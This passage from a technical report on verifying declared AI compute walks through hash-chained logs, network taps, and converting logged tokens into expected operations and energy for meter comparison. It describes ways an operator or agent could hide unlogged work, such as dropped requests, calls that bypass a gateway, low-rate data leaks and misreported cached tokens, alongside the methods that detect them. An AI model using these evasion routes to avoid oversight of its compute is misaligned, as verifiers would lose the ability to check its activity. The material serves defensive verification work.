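| 104 | 14:05, 7,000 tokens | 14:05, 7,000 tokens |
| Total | 22,000 tokens | 70,000 tokens |

The three entries in the agent's log form a valid hash chain, but the jump from request 102 to 104 suggests that a call is missing. The server's log gives its time and size. Request 103 used more than twice as many tokens as the other three together. It may have produced a reply that the agent's software rejected, or another program may have used the agent's account. If a call appears only in the agent's log, a different machine may have answered it, perhaps one outside the inventory. The verifier should match individual requests as well as totals, because an exaggerated entry can offset a missing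 one in the totals.

The log of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, can be checked against the chips' own records in the same way. If the log shows an eight-chip job ending at 14:00 but the chips' records show activity until 15:30, the operator has to explain the extra 12 chip-hours of activity.

In these examples the operator controls both logs and could remove request 103 from each. PeerReview has the same limitation. It can detect misbehavior only when the misbehavior affects a message that reaches an honest computer, so two dishonest computers can hide an exchange between themselves. Matching is therefore most informative when the two sides have different interests, as when an outside customer pays for each token. PeerReview is also limited to some hundreds of computers if it must catch every instance of detectable misbehavior, because the message traffic this requires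 grows with the square of the number of computers. It can cover many more if users accept a small chance of missing an instance.

Several methods make a second record harder to erase. Koisser and Sadeghi let the other party get a receipt from the trusted third party, which proves that an event was in the log even if someone later destroys the log. Schneier and Kelsey have machines write each other's latest hashes into their own logs, so anyone who shortens one log has to alter others as well. *Fides* (Maiyya, Cho and colleagues, 2020) copies a database's log to every server, and an auditor can identify the complete version as long as one server is honest. When one operator runs all the servers, the verifier can't count on any of them being honest and should hold a copy of the hashes itself.

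### Copying the traffic with network taps

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable. It can produce a record without relying on the operator's software. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes taps on the links that connect groups of AI servers to the outside. The system would work as follows:

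1. A glass splitter sends a copy of the light in each optical fiber to a tap.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, without interpreting it, and sends out only the hashes. The operator and the verifier both store them and note when they arrived.
3. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it exactly. It also writes a manifest that states which hashes belong to which prompt, reply or file.
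4. Later, the verifier selects some of the hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching traffic to a group of isolated computers inside the data center, some of which the verifier trusts and some of which the operator trusts.
5. These computers check the traffic against the hashes and the manifest, run the declared model call again, and release only a brief verdict.

An operator could leave a call out of the manifest, but the hashes would still cover the call's traffic. If the verifier selected those hashes, the operator would have to produce traffic that matched no entry in its manifest. The verifier would also notice if a tap stopped working, because its hashes would stop arriving. The sampling formula for the inventory applies here too. If one in a thousand declarations is false, about 2,300 checks give a 90 percent chance of finding one.

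Cankaya presents the design as a draft and asks readers to find its faults. A major fault for reconciliation is that the taps would not normally cover the much faster links between chips. A job that stays within a group of servers is visible only when its code, data or results pass a tap. A group could be as small as a few hundred chips for model calls, but might have to include the whole cluster for training. If an agent and its model run in the same group, the calls between them never reach a tap, so the two should be in separate groups.

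It is also unclear how much ordinary traffic an operator could explain, since much of it is unrelated to training or model calls. Data might also leave by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya expects defenses could reduce such leaks to below a few kilobits per second but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, about 320 megabytes could leave in 30 days, which is far too little for the weights of a large model but plenty for the code and results of a small experiment.

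### Events that reach no recorder

Each additional recorder makes an event less likely to go unrecorded, but no set of records can prove that it is complete. Zhao's argument in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also applies to heartbeats, receipts and tap hashes, since an event that touched none of the recorders would leave them all unchanged. Schneier and Kelsey similarly conclude that, because an attack may go unlogged, nobody can be certain from a log that a machine was still uncompromised at a given time.

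*Agent Flight Recorder* suggests making the recorder harder to avoid. Agents would use their tools through a gateway program, and the hardware would attest that this program was an unmodified, published version. The verifier would then not have to rely on the operator's claim that the recorder was on. However, an action that bypassed the gateway would still leave no entry.

An independent count can reveal unlogged work because every computation takes chip time and electricity, whether or not software reports it. Suppose the 700-chip-hour experiment touches no recorder and the heartbeats report the server as idle. All the hashes would still be valid. At the invented 1.4 kilowatts per busy chip, including cooling, the experiment uses about 980 kilowatt-hours, some of which the chips would have used even if idle. To notice such a small difference at a site of 10,000 chips, the verifier would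 need a very precise estimate of the compute and electricity that the logged work should have taken.

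## Converting logged tokens and jobs into expected operations

The verifier estimates how much computing the logged work should have taken by multiplying the tokens in each model call or training job by the operations per token. Counting the wrong tokens or the wrong parameters can throw the estimate off by a factor of ten or more. An estimate that is too low makes an honest operator appear to have hidden work, while one that is too high makes it easier for a dishonest operator to hide some.

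### What the log has to contain

| Field | What the verifier uses it for |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, with layers and width | Finding the right formula for the model |
| Active parameters | Operations per token |
| New input tokens, cached input tokens, output tokens | Separating tokens that the model processed from tokens whose results it reused |
| Context length of each call | The cost of attention, explained below |
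| Number format | The chip's peak rate, which differs between formats |
| Tokens, sequence length, batch size and recomputation setting of each training job | Operations per job |
| Chip model, number of chips, start and end times | Chip-hours and utilization |

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, calculates utilization from a similar "workload card". Failed and cancelled jobs also need entries because they used chip time.

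Some agents already log token counts, but which tokens count as input can differ between agents. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Both agents record token usage for every model call by default. Codex's input total includes cached tokens. Claude Code's input figure excludes them, and a separate field records new tokens just added to the cache. A verifier who treated each input figure as the number of new tokens would count Codex's cached tokens as new work and miss some of Claude Code's new tokens.

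### Two operations per parameter

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called parameters, or weights. To process a token, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so processing one token (a forward pass) takes about 2N operations in a model with N parameters.

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains that this costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because the chip has to compute gradients for both the weights and the inputs. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, and a job that trains on D tokens takes

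training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

At the invented site, the agents' model has 200 billion active parameters and processed 10^13 tokens in the 30 days. At 2N FLOP per token, it used 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The logs also contain a job that trained a model with 20 billion active parameters on 2.5 × 10^13 tokens. At 6N FLOP per token, this job used 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The site's declared compute is therefore 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

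The operator and the verifier should agree on the formula before the period starts, because published formulas differ. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which estimates the energy use of language models, assumes about six operations per parameter for a forward pass. Under that assumption, the site's model calls would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The extra 8 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough to cover 8,000 small experiments of 10^21 FLOP each.

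### Attention and long contexts

The 2N rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the tokens before it and combines information from them. The number of operations attention needs grows with the context length, the number of tokens the model has to take into account. In a standard model with L layers of width d, attention adds roughly 4 × t × d × L operations for a token with t tokens before it. In training, a token in a sequence of S tokens has S/2 tokens before it on average, and including the backward pass triples the number of operations. This gives the formula in *CWM*, 6 × S × d × L operations per token.

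Suppose the site's 200-billion-parameter model has 100 layers of width 13,000. With 4,000 tokens of context, attention adds about 2 × 10^10 operations per token to the 4 × 10^11 for the parameters, or 5 percent. With 100,000 tokens it adds 5.2 × 10^11, more than the parameters require. Coding agents often work with contexts this long. The median call that Zhu and colleagues recorded had about 119,000 cached tokens. If each of the site's 10^13 tokens had 100,000 others before it, the model calls would take 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^24. For a million-token prompt to a model with 405 billion parameters, *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) calculates 8.1 × 10^17 operations for the parameters and 4.1 × 10^18, about five times as many, for attention.

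Some newer models avoid most of this computation. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that GLM-5 reads only 2,048 selected earlier tokens, although a separate component still scores all of them to make the selection. With the same limit, attention in the invented model would add less than 3 percent, plus the computation for scoring. The site's figure of 4 × 10^24 FLOP assumes a model of this kind.

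Leaving out attention also makes the count too low for small training jobs. In *ForgeTrain* (2026), attention accounted for 18.8 percent of the operations for a model with 500 million parameters and 26.5 percent for one with 130 million, both with sequences of 4,096 tokens. For such jobs, the verifier should add up the operations layer by layer.

The parties also have to agree on how to count attention. Attention needs to compare each token only with earlier ones, so about half of all possible comparisons are unnecessary, but some formulas count them anyway. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) identifies the treatment of attention as the most important difference between the common formulas. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports utilization for one training run as 43.7 percent when all comparisons are counted and 38.9 percent when only the necessary half are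 counted.

### Cached prompts

An agent sends its whole history to the model with every call. To avoid processing it again, the server keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache. Tokens that come from the cache don't require the 2N operations, but they still count toward the context length because new tokens attend to them.

The correction can be large. Of the 54.9 billion input tokens that Zhu and colleagues recorded, 95.7 percent came from the cache. The models processed only the remaining input and the output, about 2.5 billion tokens, so applying 2N to every logged token would overstate this part of the work by a factor of 22. In the same proportions, the site's 10^13 processed tokens would correspond to 2.2 × 10^14 logged tokens, and counting them all would give 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP, over three times what the site could perform at its peak rate. A verifier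 would notice an error of that size but might miss one of 20 percent.

Other workloads reuse much less. In *The Storage View Of KV Cache*, Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026) calculated that with unlimited storage, the reuse rate would be 74 percent for a set of chats and 71 percent for a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, but only 20 percent for a research agent. That agent made about 40 model calls per task but divided them among sub-agents with short, separate histories. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025) found ideal reuse rates of 62 and 54 percent in two traces from a large cloud provider.

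Real caches run out of space, so they fall short of these ideals. In *Capture the lifecycle* (2026), which replayed three agent workloads on a small cluster, the average rate was 28 percent under one way of managing the cache and 40 percent under another. The agent's software can also lower the rate. *EfficientAgent* (2026) reports that it fell from 96.5 percent to between 51 and 61 percent when the software condensed the agent's earlier history, because the rewritten text no longer matched the cache.

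For the same prompts, a server with a 28 percent cache hit rate processes about 17 times as many input tokens as one with a 95.7 percent rate. The verifier therefore needs the number of cached tokens for every call, not a typical rate. Errors in this number matter more for agents than for chatbots because coding agents have about 21 times as many prompt tokens per output token, according to *CacheWise* (2026).

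An operator that reported cached tokens as new ones would inflate its declared compute and shrink the unexplained compute. The verifier can look for calls that repeat a recent prompt but report few cached tokens. Such a report can still be accurate, because servers discard cached results. Most of the cache misses in the coding sessions came after the user had paused to read or type.

### Mixture-of-experts models

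Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them for each token. For these models, N in the formulas is the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for a model that uses all of its 405 billion parameters. The 6N rule gives 222 billion for DeepSeek-V3 if N counts only active parameters, which is close to their estimate, but 4,026 billion, about 16 times too many, if N counts all 671 billion.

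Honest operators can miscount operations. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on 288 chips at NVIDIA. The training software assumed that the model's experts worked on wider data than they did, which inflated its operation count about threefold. It reported a utilization of 54 percent, while counters on the chips indicated 26 percent. Correcting the formula lowered the software's figure to 18 percent, which was closer to the counters' figure but still didn't match it. In another case, the software counted all of a model's layers as the same kind when the model had several kinds. The verifier should therefore do its own calculation from the model's architecture instead of accepting a total from the operator's software.

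### Tokens outside the visible reply

With speculative decoding, a small component guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. The main model processes wrong guesses too, but they never appear in the output. DeepSeek-V3 guesses one token beyond the next, and 80 to 90 percent of these guesses are right. Each pass then handles two positions and produces 1.8 to 1.9 tokens, which adds 5 to 11 percent to the main model's operations per output token. Guessing further ahead can add more. A system that checked eight positions to gain three tokens would need 2.7 times the operations calculated from its output tokens alone. For coding agents the correction is usually small because output makes up only about 7 percent of the tokens they process. At DeepSeek-V3's rates it would add less than 1 percent to the total.

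Reasoning models generate reasoning tokens before they answer, and users often can't read them. In the Codex sessions, these made up 36.8 million of the 90.1 million output tokens, or 41 percent. A verifier who estimated output from the visible text would miss all of them. The output counts in both agents' logs already include reasoning tokens, so adding them to those counts would count them twice. Claude Code doesn't report them separately.

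In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at tasks, called rollouts, software scores them, and the model then trains on some of them. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) counts generation and training separately, and a log should do the same. If the model trains once on everything it generates, each token takes 2N operations to generate and 6N to train on, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total. If the model trains on only one rollout in four, and the rollouts are equally long, it generates four tokens for each one it trains on. Generation then takes 8N operations per training token, or 57 percent of the total. The rollouts may appear in both the model server's log and the training job's log, so they need a shared job number to keep the verifier from counting them twice.

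### From operations to chip-hours

Each of the site's chips can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour, so the declared work would take 1.94 million chip-hours at full utilization. Real utilization is lower, and the table shows how much chip time appears unused under three assumptions about utilization.

| Assumed utilization | Chip-hours for the declared work | Share of the site's 7.2 million | Chip-hours that look free | Experiments of 700 chip-hours that would fit |
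|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.5 million | 90% | 0.7 million | about 1,000 |
| 40% | 4.9 million | 68% | 2.3 million | about 3,300 |
| 50% | 3.9 million | 54% | 3.3 million | about 4,700 |

Baker and colleagues say that training runs commonly achieve around 50 percent. Averages over many jobs can be much lower. Pedersen and colleagues found about 20 percent for training across a group of large NVIDIA clusters over two weeks, where 35 to 50 percent would count as healthy, though only about a fifth of the workloads reported a figure. In a separate set of 608 training jobs, the average was 25.1 percent. The example site can't have done its declared work at 20 percent, because that would take 9.7 million chip-hours, more than the site has. A verifier with good evidence that the chips ran at 20 percent would have to conclude that the operator had overstated its work.

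For a training job with a detailed log, the verifier can calculate utilization instead of assuming it. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) gives the usual formula:

utilization = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second

Suppose the site's log shows that the training job ran on 3,000 chips for about 29 days. The job therefore processed 10 million tokens per second, at 1.2 × 10^11 operations per token. That is 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second, or 40 percent of the chips' combined peak of 3 × 10^18. The 40 percent figure is only as reliable as the logged number of chips. If 1,000 of them had been doing something else, the other 2,000 would have run at 60 percent of their peak. That would be unusually good but perhaps not impossible, so the verifier should re-execute part of the job to see what utilization the job can reach.

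Model calls need their own utilization figure, ideally one for reading prompts and another for writing replies. The chip can process a long prompt efficiently. The million-token prompt above ran at 502 trillion operations per second on each H100, about half the chip's peak. When the model writes a reply, it produces one token or a few at a time, and the chip often spends longer fetching data from memory than calculating. If the site's model calls ran at 30 percent of peak and its training at 40 percent, the declared work would take 5.8 million chip-hours, or 80 percent of the total.

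The peak rate also depends on the number format. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,978 trillion with 8-bit ones. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports a rate of 368 trillion per H100 for training DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit numbers, which is 37 percent of the 16-bit peak but 19 percent of the 8-bit peak. A utilization figure is therefore of little use unless the log records which peak it refers to. When a job mixes formats, the verifier should calculate the time for each part at its own peak rate and add the times.

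### Operations that the model does not need

So far the count has covered model operations, the operations that the model's mathematics requires, but chips often perform more. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes model operations from hardware operations, which are all the operations a chip carries out.

Recomputation is the main reason for the difference in training. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, and for a large model these may not fit in memory. The software can discard them and recalculate them when needed. Recomputing everything amounts to a second forward pass, which raises the count from 6N to about 8N operations per token. In NVIDIA's training runs, this increased the running time by 30 to 40 percent. Korthikanti and colleagues showed that it is usually enough to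 recompute a few parts that take up a lot of memory but require few operations. For two large models, this added only 1.6 and 2.7 percent to the operations. Operators still use selective recomputation. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), it shortened each training step on 1,024 chips from 28.9 to 26.9 seconds.

At the example site, full recomputation would raise the training job from 3 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^24 hardware operations. If the log omitted this recomputation, the extra 10^24 operations could look like a thousand hidden experiments. Selective recomputation at the rates above would add the equivalent of 50 to 80 experiments.

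Some recomputation is built into standard software. In *FlashAttention-3* (2024), a widely used program, the backward pass of attention takes 2.5 times as many operations as the forward pass, instead of twice as many. Chips also perform extra operations because they multiply tables of numbers in blocks of fixed size and fill incomplete blocks with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues measured an average excess of 2 to 3 percent for large tables whose dimensions suited the blocks, and around 5 percent for other large tables. For small tables the excess could be more than 50 percent, so it is especially hard to predict how many operations the hardware will perform in small experiments.

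According to Baker and colleagues, running a finished model involves no recomputation by default. Agents cause some anyway. When memory runs out, a server may suspend a request, discard its cached results and calculate them again later. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, cache misses led the models to process 3.8 times as many tokens as the new input contained. A log includes this repeated work if it counts every token the model processed, but not if it counts only new text.

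### Three ways to compare the totals

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare declared work with outside measurements. The three differ in what the verifier measures and what it has to assume.

| Option | What the verifier measures | How it credits declared work | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hours in which chips were active | Declared operations ÷ (peak rate × utilization) | The work ran efficiently |
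| B | Hardware operations, estimated from sensors such as power meters | Declared operations × allowed ratio of hardware to model operations | Chips recomputed no more than the agreed amount |
| C | Hours in which chips were active, and a physical pattern such as power use over time | Chip-hours whose pattern matches that of verified work | Other work can't produce the same pattern in less time |

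Option A leaves room for hidden work if the assumed utilization is too low and causes false alarms if it is too high. At the example site, the difference between assuming 40 and 50 percent is about a million chip-hours.

Option B doesn't depend on utilization, because an operation counts the same whether the chip was running quickly or slowly. The strictest version sets the allowed ratio to 1, which assumes no recomputation. If the example site's training job used full recomputation, the operator would then have to explain the extra 10^24 operations. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on a ratio and that the operator stay within it. They warn that banning recomputation would make training considerably less efficient. The strict versions of A and B therefore conflict for training, because A assumes that the operator chose the most efficient method, which may involve recomputation.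 The two are compatible for model calls.

Under option C, the verifier records the patterns that known work produces in measurements taken outside the chip, and accepts only the hours that match. This can support option A, because a change that made the declared work unexpectedly efficient might also change its pattern. It is still unclear whether an operator could fit the same work into fewer hours without changing the pattern. The recordings also have to cover every kind of declared work, since Kimpson found that a monitor with incomplete recordings can miss hidden training without giving any warning.

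Each option starts from the declared operations, so an error in counting tokens or parameters affects all three. Baker and colleagues propose checking the count by rerunning parts of the declared work and measuring the operations with profiling software or the chip's counters. Option B also depends on the energy per operation, which is the weak point of the energy test Kimpson and colleagues examined.

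## Converting expected operations into expected energy

To compare the logs with a power meter, the verifier has to work out how much electricity the declared work should have used. The calculation starts from this relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Total power draw is the power used for arithmetic plus overhead. For a single chip, overhead is the idle draw, and for a whole building it also includes the host processors, the network and the cooling.

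Suppose one of the example site's chips trains a model at 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 40 percent of its peak, and each operation takes 1.25 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The arithmetic needs 500 watts. If the chip draws 100 watts when idle, it draws 600 watts in total while training. Its energy use over a month is the energy per operation times the number of operations, plus the idle power times the length of the month.

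The number of operations comes from the logs, but the energy per operation varies even on the same chip. Kimpson and colleagues derive it from how transistors work. It depends on how much circuitry an operation involves, what share of that circuitry switches, and the square of the supply voltage. Narrow number formats involve less circuitry, and fetching data from distant memory involves more. The values being processed also affect the energy, because multiplying zeros switches few transistors.

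Clock speed affects energy use only indirectly. Halving the clock speed alone halves the number of operations per second but leaves the energy per operation unchanged. However, a slower clock usually comes with a lower voltage, which reduces the energy per operation, while the job takes longer and so uses more overhead energy. *The Joule Point* (2026) found that the energy per model call therefore falls at first as the chip slows down, then rises again. Baker and colleagues, who consider the reverse calculation, from measured power to operations, also list temperature, cooling and wear as influences.

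### Why a token has no single energy cost

Reading a prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, whereas writing a reply step by step is limited mostly by memory speed. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes reading as drawing high power for a short time and writing as drawing lower power for a long time. Writing a token usually takes several times as much energy as reading one, although both take about 2N operations.

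Batch size, the number of requests the chip handles at once, matters most when the model is writing output. The chip loads the model's weights at every step, and with 100 requests in the batch, the energy used for loading is spread over 100 new tokens. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured 46 models in 1,858 configurations on Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200. Larger batches reduced the energy per token by a factor of three to five.

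Each request has its own context, however, so batching does not spread the energy used to load it across requests. Long contexts also fill the memory, which leaves room for fewer requests. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, let four reasoning models write up to 128,000 tokens per answer. Tokens near the end used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those near the beginning. Long prompts also raise the energy per token. In *Towards Green AI* (2026), the average for Deepseek-6.7B rose from 5.22 to 8.59 joules with longer inputs, although the replies were about the same length.

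Number format and chip generation have less predictable effects. Yang and Armour found that 8-bit weights reduced energy use by an average of 27 percent compared with 16-bit weights when chips ran full batches. Chung and colleagues found that with 8 to 16 requests at a time, the 8-bit versions used 13 to 56 percent more energy, because converting between formats takes extra work and the chip is underused. Under the same limits on response time, the B200 typically used 35 percent less energy than the H100, but results ranged from 82 percent less to 53 percent more.

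### Measured energy per token and per request

Published figures also differ in what they count. Benchmarks mostly measure the chips alone. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, 2025) measured power at the servers' power supplies and included host processors, machines kept idle in reserve, and cooling. They found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules), compared with 0.10 watt-hours under the narrower boundary common in earlier studies. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, 2025) estimated the energy per query from token throughput, server power and overhead, assuming large-scale deployment, rather than metering individual queries. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (*The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, 2026) measured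 only the energy used while the model was generating its output.

| Source | Hardware and model | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | One B200, Qwen 3 32B | Chip energy per output token | 0.15 J for chat with 512 requests at once; 0.31 J for hard problems with 128 |
| Chung and colleagues | Same | Chip energy per response | 95 J for chat; 2,192 J for hard problems |
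| Yang and Armour | Eight H100s, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | Chip energy per output token, including reading the prompt | About 3 J |
| Niu and colleagues | One GH200, Qwen2.5-7B, 12 requests at once | Chip energy per output token, writing only | 0.32 J with about 6,000 tokens of context; 0.64 J with about 14,000 |
| Elsworth and colleagues | Google's production servers, Gemini | Chips, hosts, reserve machines and cooling, per median prompt | 0.24 Wh |
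| Oviedo and colleagues | H100 servers, models above 200 billion parameters | Estimate per query, with overhead | Median 0.31 Wh, middle half 0.16 to 0.60; 3.91 Wh when outputs are 15 times longer |

A verifier can't take a number straight from this table. The same 32-billion-parameter model used 23 times as much energy per response for one task as for another, mainly because its answers were longer. Google's figure and the estimate by Oviedo and colleagues are per prompt, which is too coarse for agents whose calls range from a few hundred tokens to more than 100,000. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) is more useful as a tool than as a source of figures. It measures the power of chips, servers and whole systems without special meters, and it separates the energy used to read the prompt from the energy used to write the response.

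### How closely formulas match measurements

*SweetSpot* (Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) compared several formulas for energy use with measurements of 13 small models on H100s, using inputs and outputs of 64 to 4,096 tokens. Assuming a constant energy per output token gave an average error of 130 percent. A formula with input length, output length and their product had an error of 31 percent. Adding the square of each length, to account for attention, and a fixed amount of energy per request reduced the error to 1.8 percent.

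The researchers calculated these errors on the same measurements they used to set each formula's coefficients, so errors on new workloads may be larger. The prompts were also much shorter than those of coding agents. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) covers inputs of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens, a more relevant range, and argues that reading deserves more attention as contexts grow.

Niu and colleagues did a harder test, fixing their formula's coefficients before trying it on batch sizes and context lengths they had not used before. The formula predicts the energy used to write each output token by adding a small constant to three terms, which are proportional to the weights loaded (divided by the batch size), the cached context loaded, and the time taken. For Qwen2.5-7B on a GH200, the coefficients were about 0.12 joules per gigabyte of weights, 0.18 joules per gigabyte of context, and 140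 joules per second. Across three models and two kinds of chip, the average energy in each test condition was within 2.3 percent of the prediction. Errors reached 35 percent when the time term was left out and 29 percent when time was the only term.

The formula needs the actual running time and the actual average batch size, which changes as requests finish. Using the initial batch size instead raised the error from less than 1 percent to almost 10 percent. The verifier therefore needs logs that record the number of writing steps and how long they took. Dividing the number of output tokens by the number of steps gives the average batch size. The formula doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, where the weights loaded depend on which experts the tokens in a batch use.

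The crudest way to predict a chip's energy use is to multiply its running time by its rated maximum power. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* that this overstated the measured energy by a factor of up to 4.1, so the verifier should not use rated power in place of measurements.

### From logged calls to an expected meter reading

The verifier can avoid relying on a single formula by measuring samples of the declared work on a reference machine that it trusts:

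1. Sort the logged work into classes. For model calls, a class combines the model, the phase (reading or writing), the number format, and a range of context lengths and batch sizes. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses similar categories and splits the energy of writing into a fixed part and an amount for each step. Every kind of training job needs a class too.
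2. Run a sample from each class on the reference machine, with the same chip model, software, clock speed and power limit as at the site. Leave out the warm-up and the end of the run, when batches are smaller than usual.
3. Subtract the machine's idle draw and divide the rest by the number of tokens. This gives the extra energy per token.
4. Multiply by the number of tokens in each class and add up the classes.
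5. Add the idle draw of every chip for the whole period, then the energy of the host processors and the network.
6. If the meter covers the building, multiply by a factor for cooling and losses in power conversion. This factor is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Google's is about 1.1.

Step 3 subtracts the idle draw so that it isn't counted twice, since step 5 adds it for both busy and idle hours. Kimpson and colleagues found that an operation appeared to use about 50% more energy when they did not separate out the baseline power.

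The reference machine should have the same type of chip as the site, because a single factor can't convert one chip type's results into another's accurately enough to calculate a total. Yang and Armour found that models ranked almost identically by energy on four kinds of hardware, but the GH200 used between 61 and 77 percent as much energy as the comparison chip, depending on the number format. Chips of the same type differ by only 2 to 3 percent in measurements by Kimpson and colleagues, provided the clock speed is known. If the operator can choose any clock speed and the verifier can't observe it, the voltage alone could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

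### The example site's expected energy

The example site's agents processed 10^13 tokens. Output is typically 7 percent of a coding agent's tokens, so 7 × 10^11 of these were output and 9.3 × 10^12 were new input. The training job processed 2.5 × 10^13 tokens. The table gives an invented low, central and high value for each parameter. The last column shows how much the site's total changes when that parameter moves from low to high and the others stay at their central values. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours.

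| Input | Low | Central | High | Energy at central value | Change in total, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, above idle | 0.4 J per token | 0.5 J | 0.6 J | 1.29 GWh | 0.62 GWh |
| Writing, above idle | 1.25 J per token | 2.5 J | 5 J | 0.49 GWh | 0.88 GWh |
| Training, above idle | 0.13 J per token | 0.15 J | 0.17 J | 1.04 GWh | 0.33 GWh |
| Idle draw | 80 W per chip | 100 W | 120 W | 0.72 GWh | 0.35 GWh |
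| Host processors and network | 180 W per chip | 200 W | 220 W | 1.44 GWh | 0.35 GWh |
| Cooling and conversion | × 1.15 | × 1.2 | × 1.25 | 1.00 GWh | 0.50 GWh |
| **Site total** | **4.7 GWh** | **6.0 GWh** | **7.7 GWh** | | |

The central estimate corresponds to an average of 8.3 megawatts. It is about 1.7 times the energy used by the chips alone, similar to the ratio that Yang and Armour cite for Google's production systems. The estimate averages 0.94 kilowatts per busy chip, including hosts and cooling, which is less than the 1.4 kilowatts assumed so far. The higher figure suits planning the wiring, which has to support chips at full load, but it would overstate their average power use.

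Writing causes the largest part of the spread, even though it accounts for only about a tenth of the energy. Its high estimate is four times its low one because the verifier is assumed not to know the batch sizes, which can change the energy per token by that much. The energy can't be much higher than 5 joules per token, because the site wouldn't have enough chip-hours. If writing takes 1.3 million chip-hours at 2.5 joules per token, it would take roughly twice that at 5 joules. The additional 1.3 million would use nearly all of the 1.4 million chip-hours left over when model calls run at 30 percent of peak and training at 40 percent.

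If the verifier obtained the batch sizes and measured the writing classes to within 10 percent, writing would contribute only 0.12 GWh to the spread. Reading would then be the largest source of uncertainty, followed by cooling. The verifier can reduce the uncertainty about cooling and hosts by metering them separately, without running any model.

Calibration is necessary because the uncalibrated low and high estimates differ by 3 GWh, enough energy for about 7,000 small experiments. A small experiment of 10^21 operations, at 1.25 picojoules per operation, adds about 420 kilowatt-hours to the site's total, including cooling.

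### Which errors average out

Some calls use more energy than the average for their class and others less, because of the numbers in them or when they joined a batch. If these differences are independent, they mostly cancel. When single calls vary by 50 percent around the average, the total for a million calls varies by 50 percent divided by the square root of a million, or 0.05 percent. Random noise in a meter's readings averages out in the same way over a long enough period.

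An error in the average energy per token does not shrink as the number of calls grows. If the reference machine uses 3 percent less energy per token than the site's chips, the verifier's estimate will be 3 percent too low however many calls it covers. When Niu and colleagues applied coefficients from one GH200 to another in the same server, the predictions were too low in all nine test conditions, typically by 2.6 percent and at most by 3.7 percent. Averaging several reference chips reduces the error if chips differ randomly. With differences of about 3 percent, the average of 30 reference chips should be within about half a percent of the site's average. Averaging does not help if all the site's chips run hotter than the reference chips or at a different clock speed.

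Classes that are too broad cause a similar error. In measurements by Niu and colleagues, energy per token rose from 0.32 to 0.61 joules when the context grew from about 6,000 to 10,000 tokens. Much of the increase probably came from the software, which appears to have switched to a slower way of running the model for contexts over 8,192 tokens. A class covering both sides of that limit would give the wrong average unless the sample had the same mix of context lengths as the site's calls. The verifier should therefore choose samples at random from the log and look for such jumps before setting class boundaries.

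Calibrations also go out of date. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy per median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in one year. An old calibration could make the expected energy far too high, and hidden work could use the difference without being detected. The operator should report every change of model, serving software or power setting, and the verifier should recalibrate the affected classes before the next period.

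## Reading the counters on the chips

The verifier now has estimates of how many operations the declared work should take and how much energy it should use. AI chips count their own activity, and these counts are the easiest measurements to compare with the estimates. But they are hard to trust because the operator runs the software that reads them.

### What the counters measure

An AI chip contains many compute units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. The H100 has 132. Each one contains tensor units, which multiply tables of numbers and do nearly all the arithmetic in a language model. A program that runs on the chip is called a kernel, and a training job launches a great many of them.

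| Counter | Meaning | Use in reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Share of time in which at least one kernel was running | Finding busy and idle hours |
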